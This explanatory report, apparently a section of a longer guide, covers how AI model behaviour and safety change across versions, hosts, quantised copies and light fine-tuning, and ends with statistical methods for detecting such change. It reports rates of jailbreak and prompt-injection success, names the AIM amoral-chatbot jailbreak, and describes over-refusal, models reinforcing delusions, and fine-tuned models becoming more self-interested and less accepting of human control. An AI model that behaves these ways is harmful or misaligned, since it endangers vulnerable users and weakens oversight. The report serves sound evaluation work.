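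OpenAI described a different approach for GPT-5.6, released in June 2026. On both the API and Codex, an extra check could delay an answer before the service delivered or withheld it. Codex might offer a retry with the faster but less capable GPT-5.6 Luna, and OpenAI promised that it would "not silently switch models through this control", a promise that covers only that control. After many flagged requests, the checks could temporarily run on everything an account sent to certain models, including questions unrelated to cybersecurity or biology. The 31 July version of OpenAI's description, *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, no longer mentions the faster model.

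By late November, OpenAI's API rules for its specialised cybersecurity models described errors and suspensions but did not mention rerouting. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a customer whose traffic passes certain thresholds may temporarily lose access to the model, and requests then return the error code `cyber_policy`. If the customer labels each end user with a `safety_identifier`, OpenAI may suspend only that user; otherwise it may suspend the whole organisation. OpenAI may also block individual requests from organisations whose data it does not retain, sometimes in the middle of a streamed answer.

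These errors are easier to notice than a refusal returned with HTTP 200, but they can stop an entire application. OpenAI also warns that its API safeguards differ from those in Codex, so a test in one doesn't show how the other will behave. The model behind an alias can also depend on which cybersecurity access OpenAI has approved for the account, so two teams that send the same alias may reach different models.

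Google does not appear to have said publicly whether it ever passes a flagged Gemini request to another model. Customers can compare the model named in each Gemini response with the one they requested, but, as with Fable 5 in June, a matching name would not rule out a weakened answer.

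## Can behaviour change while the model ID stays the same?

A model's behaviour can change while its ID stays the same. Anthropic promises to keep the weights behind each ID fixed, but that promise does not cover the router, safety classifiers and sampling code around them. According to Anthropic, infrastructure updates occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. The effects were larger in August 2025, when three faults in Anthropic's serving stack gave some users worse answers for weeks, although the models' IDs and weights had not changed.

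Changes to the software that sends the requests can also change the answers, as happened with Claude Code in spring 2026. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run, also vary between hosts because each host builds its own serving stack.

### Why temperature zero doesn't guarantee identical answers

Some variation is normal even when nobody has changed the service. At a temperature of zero, the sampling code always picks the likeliest token (greedy decoding), so the same request should in theory always get the same answer. *Same Prompt, Different Answer*, a preprint that reports 4,104 experiments with eight models and five API providers, found that models behind APIs reproduced their own output only 22.1% of the time under these conditions, compared with 95.6% for models on local machines. The differences are easy to overlook because the answers scored above 0.97 out of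 1 on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning.

The variation starts with rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, then does the same with the second 4, so the total is 1,000. If it starts with 4 + 4 and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

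Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why the order changes from one request to the next. A server handles several customers' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. Kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic, divide their sums differently for large and small batches. The clinic's question may therefore produce slightly different probabilities at 3 a.m. and at noon. If two tokens are almost equally likely, this can change which one is more likely, and the rest of the answer then follows from a different word.

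Engineers can write kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, but these kernels run somewhat slower. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes this option for SGLang, a program for serving models. Customers of a managed API benefit only if their host uses such kernels. Otherwise, a single changed answer is weak evidence that the service has changed, even at temperature zero.

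### Three faults at Anthropic in August 2025

Users began reporting worse answers from Claude in early August 2025. Anthropic found these reports hard to distinguish from ordinary complaints and began investigating only in late August, when the reports had become more frequent. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) traces the worse answers to three overlapping faults and states that the company never lowers a model's quality because of demand, time of day or server load.

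| Fault | Dates | Anthropic's own API | Amazon Bedrock | Google Cloud's Vertex AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Router sent requests to the wrong servers | Began 5 August; fix complete by 16 September, or 18 September on Bedrock | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests at the peak | Under 0.0004% of requests |
| Out-of-place characters in answers | 25 August to 2 September | Some answers from Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Unaffected | Unaffected |
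| Sampling code dropped the likeliest token | Began 25 or 26 August (the postmortem gives both); rolled back on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 | Haiku 3.5, and possibly some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Unaffected | Unaffected |

In the first fault, the router sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming one-million-token context window (the amount of text a model can take into account at once). Anthropic does not explain why these servers gave worse answers to shorter requests. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change sent many more short requests to these servers, and the worst-affected hour came two days later.

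Some users were affected much more than the averages suggest. About 30% of Claude Code users during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Routing was sticky, so someone whose first message went to a wrong server was likely to get the same server for the next one. Other users saw nothing unusual, so the reports contradicted each other.

The share of misrouted requests also depended on the host. Its peak on Anthropic's own API was almost 90 times its peak on Bedrock. Two clinics that had pinned the same version of Sonnet 4, one on each service, could therefore have had quite different experiences in the last days of August.

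The second fault came from a misconfiguration of the Anthropic API servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. A speed optimisation sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that didn't belong in the answer. A few people who asked questions in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the reply, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. Anthropic also runs Claude on Amazon's and Nvidia's chips, and each type needs its own optimisations, so a fault can affect one type but not the others.

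### How the likeliest token disappeared

The third fault was in the code that picks each token. Claude uses top-p sampling, which keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999, and then chooses among them at random. Excluding very unlikely words prevents nonsense. The code has to sort the tokens by probability, and because Claude's models are too large for one chip, it must first collect the probabilities from many chips.

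Anthropic's models calculate those probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but part of the TPU is designed for 32-bit numbers, which hold more digits. By default, the compiler, which translates the code into instructions for the chip, can convert some steps to 32 bits to save time. Two steps that should agree on the most likely token may then use slightly different numbers.

A simplified example shows how a token can get lost this way. Suppose the most likely token has a probability of 0.4012. One step calculates the highest probability in 32 bits and gets 0.4012. The next step keeps only tokens with at least that probability, but it works in 16 bits, which rounds 0.4012 to about 0.4004. The code then discards the most likely token because its rounded probability is below 0.4012.

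In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its TPU code occasionally dropped the most likely token at temperature zero, and it added a workaround. In August 2025, it rewrote the sampling code to remove a precision mismatch. Its engineers believed this fixed the root cause, so they removed the workaround.

But the workaround had also been hiding a fault in a different routine, approximate top-k, which finds the most probable tokens quickly by accepting possible errors among the least probable ones. Those errors would normally make little difference. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, though, the routine returned completely wrong results and could leave out the most probable token. The fault appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after the routine and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

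Anthropic replaced the routine with an exact one and moved more of the calculation to 32 bits. It could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there as a precaution. The repair could also alter answers slightly under the same model ID and top-p value, because some tokens near the top-p threshold might now fall on the other side of it. Anthropic advised that in rare cases customers might benefit from adjusting their top-p setting.

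### Why the company's tests missed the faults

Before a change reaches all users, Anthropic runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, checks some answers by hand and releases the change to a small group. These checks missed all three faults. One reason is that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a wrong token in the middle of a long answer may not affect the final result. Anthropic also admitted relying too heavily on noisy evaluations, in which a small decline is hard to distinguish from random variation.

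The routing fault was also difficult to catch because an evaluation on a correctly configured server can't show that the router is sending users' requests to other servers. Anthropic promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems and to develop tests that better distinguish working from broken versions of its code. It also added a check for unexpected characters before each release.

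Privacy controls slowed the investigation because they limit when engineers can read conversations that users haven't submitted as feedback. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine traffic change.

A customer would have had even less evidence of the problem. At the initial misrouting rate of 0.8%, a customer who tested the model's behaviour with 50 independent requests would have had about a two-in-three chance of never reaching a wrong server.

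### Claude Code in spring 2026

In March 2026, users began to complain that Claude Code had become less capable. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the problems to three changes in the application layer, the software that builds each request and handles the answer. The changes affected Claude Code, the office tool Claude Cowork and the Claude Agent SDK, a library for building agents. They did not affect Anthropic's API, so an application that sent its own requests to the same models had none of these problems.

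| Change | In force | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Earlier reasoning deleted on every turn | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Instruction to write briefly | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Reasoning effort controls how long a model works on a problem before it answers. At the high setting, Opus 4.6 sometimes took so long that Claude Code appeared frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results but much shorter waits, so the company made medium the default and told users in a message inside the program. Most users kept the new default. After complaints, Anthropic called the change "the wrong tradeoff" and reversed it.

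The second change was meant to make resuming an old session cheaper. When a user returned after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's earlier reasoning once, but a bug made it do so on every turn for the rest of the session. Claude could still see the conversation but gradually lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. The bug also prevented the service from reusing stored work, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

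The brevity instruction limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless a task needed more detail. Anthropic had seen no decline in several weeks of testing. During the investigation, it ran a broader set of evaluations and removed individual lines of the system prompt to measure their effect. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic immediately removed the instruction.

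The reasoning bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests and Anthropic's own use of the product. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated display change hid it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic searched for more than a week before finding the cause.

According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping Product Changes*, the user Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had moved from researching a problem first to editing code first. Her analysis did not establish the cause. One commenter quoted by InfoQ said that people notice a drop in quality when they work with the tool directly, but that in an automated pipeline it can go unnoticed until several tasks later.

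A customer's own application can drift in the same way, because it controls the same parts of the request. Claude Code sends the effort level to Anthropic's API as a request parameter, and it used a header to make the API delete the old reasoning. At the clinic, one engineer might lower the effort to shorten waiting times, another might cut old messages to save money, and a third might tell the assistant to keep its answers under 100 words. The model version and the guardrail would still be as approved, but a patient who mentioned an allergy early in a conversation might get advice that ignored it.

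A software update can also cause drift. A company that built its application on the Claude Agent SDK could have picked up Anthropic's changes without editing its own code. Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026), in *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference Backend*, measured the effect of LangChain, a popular library that adds its own prompt formatting. With greedy decoding and the same weights, adding LangChain shifted the scores of a small Llama model by an average of 0.049 on a scale from 0 to 1, but those of a similarly sized Gemma model by only 0.002. Both models have about a billion parameters, far fewer than most commercial models, so the figures may not carry over. They do show that the same library can affect one model much more than another.

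### One open-weight model, many hosts

In August 2025, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tested OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b at 11 hosts on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. The median score over 32 runs was 93.3% at six hosts, 83.3% at Amazon, 80% at Azure and 36.7% at CompactifAI, a service that advertises highly compressed models (Willison, 2025, *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*).

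Azure's score was initially lower because it was running an old version of vLLM, a program for serving models, that ignored the requested reasoning effort and used medium for every request. Microsoft updated the software, and by 20 August Azure's score had risen to 93.3%. A customer who used the model that month saw its ability improve substantially under the same model name, and even this improvement would have made an earlier evaluation out of date.

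Hosts can also save money through quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, for example 8 instead of 16. The model then needs less memory but is usually somewhat less accurate. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, point out that hosts have a financial incentive to do this without telling customers, and that classifiers trained on the models' text could not tell quantised versions from the originals. *compar:IA* (2026), the French government's platform for comparing models, warns that some hosts, notably those it reaches through the routing service OpenRouter, may use lower precision without saying so.

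Knowing the precision isn't enough to predict a model's behaviour, however. Arun Jose (2025) reported that DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model, often produced illegible reasoning when served by the host Targon. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist (2026) repeated the experiment on another host, Novita, and found almost no illegible reasoning. The share of wrong answers was also lower, at 28.8% compared with 40.3% on Targon. Both hosts apparently used 8-bit weights. Jose accepted that "bad inference setups" had contaminated the original results and that the paper's evidence did not support some of its claims.

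Hidden formatting and default settings can have larger effects than precision. A chat template wraps each message in markers the model was trained to recognise, and a missing or extra marker can make the answer worse. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran the same models on identical hardware with greedy decoding, using five serving programs and a reference implementation. A small version of DeepSeek R1 scored 78.5% on school mathematics problems with the reference implementation and 61.9% with Ollama.

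Pape and colleagues traced much of this gap to two of Ollama's defaults. Ollama added a start-of-text marker even with a setting that should have left the prompt unchanged. Removing the marker raised the score by 7.35 percentage points. Ollama also penalised repeated words, which is a handicap in mathematics because a solution may need the same numbers and terms in every line. Turning the penalty off raised the score by 11.67 points.

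Smaller differences remained after the researchers aligned the prompts and defaults. Many serving programs use prefix caching, which stores and reuses the calculations for the beginning of a prompt. This changes the order in which numbers are added, and turning it off in Ollama raised the small DeepSeek model's score on a science test by 3.54 points, or seven of 198 questions. One program broke ties between equally likely tokens by taking whichever its parallel calculation happened to return. None of these optimisations consistently improved or worsened the results. The researchers ran the experiments on their own machines, so the results show how hosts can differ, but not how often commercial hosts do.

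Artificial Analysis (2026) publishes regular comparisons of commercial hosts. Since August 2026 it has compared their scores with a reference, which it gets by running the official weights of several models on its own machines, following each developer's instructions. Some hosts of GLM-5.2 cut off answers before the model had finished reasoning, and the most restrictive scored half the reference result or less on difficult science questions. Some hosts of gpt-oss-120b scored 22% on a test of tool calls, compared with 37% for the reference, because they handled the format of the calls differently. Some also produced far fewer reasoning tokens at the same effort setting.

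Big differences are not inevitable, though. Most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference within the margin of error.

If the clinic wants to summarise a long medical record, a host with a smaller context window may reject the record or process only part of it, even if it answers short questions just as well. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, found that hosts offered different context lengths for the same model in late 2025, and that some returned HTTP 200 with an empty body when a request had failed. Several of the researchers work for the company that supplied the data. It sells routing between hosts, so they have an interest in showing that the choice of host matters.

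Routing services like OpenRouter may send consecutive requests to different hosts, so their results can combine these differences. In *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026) used OpenRouter to classify sentences from British party manifestos 100 times each, with eight models at temperature zero. Depending on the model, 26% to 92% of the sentences got the same label every time. On the researchers' own hardware, the same task was perfectly reproducible.

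Using a single host would have removed only part of this variation. For five of the eight models, most of it occurred within individual hosts, as you would expect if batch sizes vary with traffic.

Differences between hosts can also shift answers in one direction. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) sent the same prompts to gpt-oss-120b by two routes and asked it to judge evidence. The verdicts agreed in 217 of 279 cases. Of the 62 that differed, 28 took a side on the first route but were "Conflicting" on the second, and five did the reverse. Random noise would tend to move verdicts both ways about equally, so a larger sample might not have averaged this difference out.

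A few reports describe such differences for Claude too. In the comments on *not pinning your openrouter provider might invalidate your …* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader described a prompt that Claude always answered correctly on Bedrock but only about 70% of the time on Anthropic's own API. The reader considered the case fairly inconsequential. Another commenter suspected differences between the chips that run Claude, but nobody in the discussion established the cause.

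## How much does safety change between versions and hosts?

Safety can change a lot from one version of a model to the next, and it does not always improve. One update to ChatGPT's default model cut its failures on a mental health test by about 90%, but a later model in the same series was about five times as likely as its predecessor to fail a jailbreak test. Researchers know much less about how safety differs between hosts, and no published study appears to compare the safety of one closed model across clouds or regions.

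Safety tests measure several things, and a model can improve on one while getting worse on another. Some tests count refusals of harmful requests, and others count refusals of harmless ones (over-refusal). Tests also measure resistance to jailbreaks and prompt injection (instructions hidden in a document or web page), and check whether the model gives out personal data. A model that refused everything would do very well on most of these tests but would be useless to the clinic.

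### GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 in 2023

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. They wrote 100 sensitive questions that a model should not answer directly and labelled the responses by hand. They also sent the questions inside AIM, a popular jailbreak with instructions to play an amoral chatbot.

| Share answered directly | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
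|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain questions | 21% | 5% | 2% | 8% |
| Questions inside AIM | 78% | 31% | 100% | 96% |

GPT-4 became safer on both tests. GPT-3.5 answered six more of the plain questions in June, which could be chance, and the jailbreak almost always worked on it in both months. GPT-4 also answered fewer harmless questions. Its response rate on 1,506 opinion poll questions fell from 97.6% in March to 22.1% in June, when it often replied that it had no personal opinions. Whether that counts as over-refusal depends on what the customer wants from the model.

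The study is better known for finding, in its first version, that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported. But all 500 test numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* added a test with 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version of GPT-4 called nearly all of them prime and the June version called nearly all of them composite, so the model's usual guess had changed rather than its ability.

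Chen and colleagues later tested GPT-4 on 500 primes and 500 composites, and found that its accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The March version did better on their composites than on the critics', probably because the critics had left out numbers with small factors. More than half of ordinary composites in the range are even, which makes them easy to recognise.

The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% in March to 10% in June because the June version put formatting marks around its code. With those marks removed, 70% of the June programs passed, compared with 52% in March.

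These objections don't apply to the sensitive questions, because people judged those answers by their content. The critics' distinction between capability and behaviour is also less reassuring for safety than for arithmetic, because refusing is a behaviour and developers' regular fine-tuning can change it. Still, the safety result comes from only 100 questions and one jailbreak.

### How an unchanged average can hide changed answers

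Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, tested five OpenAI models from 2022 and 2023 on toxicity detection, a task that content filters depend on. They treated each of the ten possible pairs of models as an update and used four prompts to classify 1,000 online comments and 174 GitHub discussions. Accuracy fell in 58.8% of the comparisons.

The effect of OpenAI's update from the March to the June version of GPT-3.5 depended on the prompt. On the online comments, the simplest prompt's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 67.1%, while the accuracy of a prompt with two worked examples rose from 73.3% to 77.4%. Customers who used the alias `gpt-3.5-turbo` got this update without changing anything.

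Overall, 10.9% of individual classifications went from right to wrong. Of the updates that improved the average, 87.9% still made at least one previously correct answer wrong. In the GitHub set, toxic discussions made up 42.5% of the examples but 90% of the newly wrong answers. A filter built on these models could therefore have missed more abuse after an update.

Average accuracy is also a poor guide here because only 41 of the 1,000 online comments were toxic. A program that called every comment harmless would have scored 95.9%, and none of the models reached that score with any prompt.

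Suppose the clinic tests versions A and B of a model with the same 1,000 difficult questions.

| | B safe | B unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safe | 910 | 40 | 950 |
| A unsafe | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

Both versions give safe answers to 95% of the questions, but 80 answers have changed. If 100 of the questions are about self-harm, version A might fail two of them and version B 22. Version B would then fail 20 fewer of the other 900. The clinic would see the same average even though safety on its most sensitive topic fell from 98% to 78%.

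Changed answers don't prove that the model has become less safe. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compared three small models with their 8-bit copies. Depending on the model, 3.0% to 10.1% of the answers changed between harmful and harmless, but the overall rate of harmful answers moved by no more than 1.2 percentage points, which is consistent with chance. The clinic should therefore send its questions to version A twice to see how many answers change without an update. It should also check whether the changes after an update cluster in one topic.

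### Successive versions in 2025 and 2026

Developers publish safety scores in system cards. They choose the tests and often make them deliberately hard, so the scores are more useful for comparing versions than for estimating how often ordinary users get unsafe answers. The table converts several of these scores into failure rates.

| Older and newer model | Test | Older model's failures | Newer model's failures |
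|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Instant, August and October 2025 | Mental health | 72.7% | 7.4% |
| Same | Personal data | 12.4% | 9.2% |
| Same | Extremism | 6.7% | 7.5% |
| GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.2 Instant | Jailbreaks | 2.4% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra | Jailbreaks for cyberattacks | 41% | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 | Prompt injection in coding | 2.09% | 0.41% |

The first three rows come from OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which compares two versions of ChatGPT's default model. Promptfoo's *GPT-5.2 Initial Trust and Safety Assessment* quotes the GPT-5.2 result from OpenAI's system card. The Astra figures are from OpenAI, and Digital Applied (2026) took the Claude figures from Anthropic's system card.

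The personal data test is the only one of these that concerns privacy, and it checks whether the model breaks OpenAI's policy on personal data. It doesn't show whether the clinic's assistant would reveal one patient's records to another.

An outside test found a similar reversal in GPT-5 at about the same time. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested the alias `gpt-5-chat-latest` in early October 2025 and compared the results with an existing benchmark from mid-August. In 14 simulated conversations of 20 turns each, another model played a person with delusions or conspiracy beliefs. In August, harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion, was about ten times as common as helpful behaviour, such as suggesting outside help. In October, helpful behaviour was more common by a similar margin.

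GPT-4o's results hardly changed between the two tests, so a difference in procedure is unlikely to explain the reversal. OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October, and the alias is meant to match that model. The update may therefore be the cause, but neither source establishes this.

Two versions can also share a name at the same time. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), ChatGPT received a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 August, while Codex and ChatGPT Work kept the July version. In simulated conversations, the August version did significantly worse on self-harm than GPT-5.5 Instant, the model it replaced in ChatGPT. OpenAI saw no such decline in tests with real users, and it released the model and promised to investigate the discrepancy. The August version resisted jailbreaks and prompt injection about as well as earlier models.

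Models that handle harmful requests more safely sometimes also over-refuse more often. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests, but Anthropic found that it handled single harmful requests somewhat worse than other recent Claude models. OpenAI, however, reported that GPT-6 Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and also refused fewer harmless ones.

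Some fixes don't reach API customers. Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 responded worse than earlier models in some discussions of suicide and self-harm. Anthropic largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt on its website, claude.ai, so the clinic would have to write and test similar instructions for its own application.

In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) sent the same 726 adversarial prompts to two generations of four model families. Half the prompts were text and half included images. Annotators gave 82,256 ratings of how harmful the answers were. The ranges below cover both kinds of prompt.

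| Older model | Successful attacks | Newer model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4–7% | GPT-5 | 26–27% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Under 3% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19–20% |
| Pixtral 12B | 63–72% | Pixtral Large | 50–60% |
| Qwen VL Plus | 32–36% | Qwen Omni | 34–35% |

The large increases for GPT and Claude warrant caution because a different group of annotators rated the newer models, and the paper's summary gives much smaller increases than its own figures for each model. In the paper's statistical model, which allows for differences between annotators, GPT-5's answers to text prompts were slightly less harmful than GPT-4o's. Its answers to prompts with images were more harmful, as in the figures for each model. Both newer models also refused outright less often, which gave annotators more text to judge.

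Safety can also get worse from one version to the next within a model family. In *DelusionEval* (2026), GPT-4o discouraged self-harm 30.0% of the time, GPT-4.1 20.3% and GPT-5.4 70.0%. Customers can't assume that the newest version is the safest for their purpose. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends treating every model update as relevant to security.

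### Quantized copies

A quantized copy of a model may still write well but refuse far fewer harmful requests. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested 51 combinations of model and number format, using six models with up to about seven billion parameters. In nine combinations, automatic quality scores held steady or improved while the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 percentage points.

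The largest drop was in a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.2 1B made with GPTQ, a common compression method. Seven of the 11 copies made with GPTQ or AWQ, a similar method, had this hidden loss of safety. Formats with five or more bits per weight changed refusal rates by less than three points. The study did not test privacy leakage.

Kaya's 4-bit copies shifted in both directions. The 4-bit copy of Llama 3.2 3B complied with 34.8% of 400 jailbreak prompts, compared with 45.0% for the original. It also refused more harmless requests that were written like jailbreaks, so it hadn't become better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

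The 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5 3B was less safe than the original in a different test. Kaya gave the models the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to each of 562 harmful requests and let them continue. An AI judge found harmful content in 18.0% of the original's replies and 24.2% of the 4-bit copy's. Human labels on a sample suggested a larger increase of 19.4 percentage points, with a wide uncertainty range (6.0 to 33.4).

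To find what caused the shifts, Kaya also changed the weights by random amounts of the same overall size as the rounding errors. The effects of these changes averaged out to nearly zero, so the shifts came from the particular pattern of rounding.

In these two studies, the label "4-bit" was a poor guide to how a model's safety would change. Kadadekar's GPTQ and AWQ copies of Llama 3.2 3B refused plain harmful requests less often than the original, by more than 20 percentage points. Kaya's copy of a model with the same name became more cautious with jailbreaks, though the formats and prompts differed between the studies. Another 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, changed refusal rates by less than three points in Kadadekar's study and caused no clear shift in Kaya's. All these models are small, so the effect on the much larger models that most commercial hosts serve is uncertain.

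### Light fine-tuning

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) reviews evidence that fine-tuning can weaken safety even when the training examples are harmless. The damage can be small on average. In one experiment it cites, nine open models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 0.68% of the time, up from 0.07% before the training.

Kaplan fine-tuned two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice and varied how much of it was subtly harmful. The tests included 35 harmful requests and 60 questions, each worded six ways, about whether the model would seek extra resources or accept human control. Harmful advice made the models more self-interested and more willing to help with harmful requests, while correct advice had far less effect. A single score across all the tests would not have shown the change.

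The Qwen model can reason before it answers, and doing so hid the problem. With reasoning on, a model trained on advice that was up to three-quarters harmful gave answers indistinguishable from those of a model trained only on correct advice. With reasoning off, the same models gave steadily worse answers as the harmful share increased. A clinic that tested a fine-tuned model with reasoning on, then turned it off to save money, could expose behaviour that never appeared in its tests. Kaplan deliberately used harmful training data, so the results don't show how often ordinary fine-tuning causes this problem.

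### One closed model on several clouds

Existing safety comparisons generally test each model on only one host. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025), for instance, tested Claude Sonnet 4 only through Bedrock, so its results can't show whether the model would have been safer on Google Cloud or Anthropic's own API.

Safety is likely to differ somewhat between hosts, because guardrail defaults and fallback vary between clouds and hosts can add their own filters. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that Google's Vertex AI checks images sent to Claude for child abuse material, in addition to Anthropic's own safeguards. But these differences are in the service around the model, and nobody has measured how much they change the rate of harmful answers.

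The closest evidence comes from comparisons of APIs with chat websites. In 56 conversations, Kirgis and colleagues found nearly twice as much harmful behaviour from GPT-4o through the API as on ChatGPT's website, where the model suggested outside help 40 times as often. For GPT-5, the difference was smaller and went the other way. OpenAI says the API models match those on the website, but the researchers couldn't verify this. Anthropic also found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, with the website's safety instructions, than through the API without a system prompt.

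A proper comparison of clouds would need several precautions:

- Researchers would send identical prompts to the same pinned version on each cloud, with the same system prompt, reasoning effort and sampling settings. To compare regions, they would use deployments that keep processing in one place.
- They would run the tests once with each cloud's default filters and once with the filters matched as closely as possible. The first run would show what a typical customer gets, and the second would help isolate the model and its serving stack.
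- For each refusal, they would record whether the model, a guardrail or a provider classifier caused it, and whether a fallback model answered.
- They would alternate between clouds throughout the day and repeat the test on each one to measure normal variation.

The study would also have to be large. If a model gave harmful answers to 5% of prompts on one cloud and 7% on another, researchers would need about 2,200 independent prompts on each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test. They would also need the providers' permission, since thousands of harmful requests could get their accounts suspended before the study was finished.

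## How can a customer test whether the model behind an API has changed?

A customer can save a model's answers to a fixed set of prompts, run the same prompts again later, and use a statistical test to decide whether the two sets of answers differ by more than chance. The cheapest methods need only 10 to 15 very short answers per test and can detect tiny changes to a model. These methods can't show whether the model has become less safe, so the customer also needs a behavioural test with questions about the risks that matter to them.

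Some APIs also return values that can indicate a change, such as the name of the model that answered or OpenAI's `system_fingerprint` field. These values are easy to record, and a new one is a good reason to run a test. An unchanged value is weaker evidence that the model is the same, because it relies on the provider's own reporting. Researchers also use "fingerprint" to mean a pattern in a model's answers that outsiders can measure.

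### Why single answers aren't enough

A customer cannot reliably tell whether a model has changed by sending the same prompt twice, months apart, and comparing the answers, because rounding differences can change the text even at temperature zero. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several hosts and to their own copies of Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, always taking the most likely token. The hosts' answers never exactly matched the local ones.

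Asking the model what it is doesn't work either. The models Cai and colleagues tested could usually name their family and developer, but they gave their size or number format correctly less than 5% of the time. A hidden instruction could also make models from companies other than Meta claim to be Llama.

A two-sample test treats the baseline answers and the new answers as random draws from two probability distributions. The null hypothesis is that the two distributions are the same. The customer calculates a statistic that measures how far apart the samples are. The p-value is the probability of getting a statistic at least that large if nothing has changed.

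A permutation test is one way to find the p-value. Suppose the clinic has 50 answers from March and 50 from September. It calculates the statistic for these two groups, then randomly splits all 100 answers into two new groups of 50 and calculates the statistic again. If it repeats the random split 1,000 times and four of the splits give a value at least as large as the original, the p-value is about 0.004.

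Such a test can report a change that did not happen (a false alarm) or miss a real one. The customer sets the rate of false alarms by choosing a significance level, often 5%. The test's power is the probability that it detects a change of a given size, and it rises with the number of answers. A test that finds no change may have had too little power to detect one.

Suppose the clinic's assistant refused 2% of ordinary questions in March, and the true rate is now 4%. The number of prompts needed in each sample is approximately

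n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates, 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and 0.84 to 80% power. With 0.02 and 0.04, the answer is about 1,140 prompts per sample. With only 100 per sample, the clinic would expect two refusals in March and four in September, and it would miss the change almost nine times in ten.

The formula assumes the answers are independent. Sending 114 questions ten times each would give the clinic less information than sending 1,140 different questions, because a model that refuses a question once will probably refuse it again.

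### Comparing whole answers

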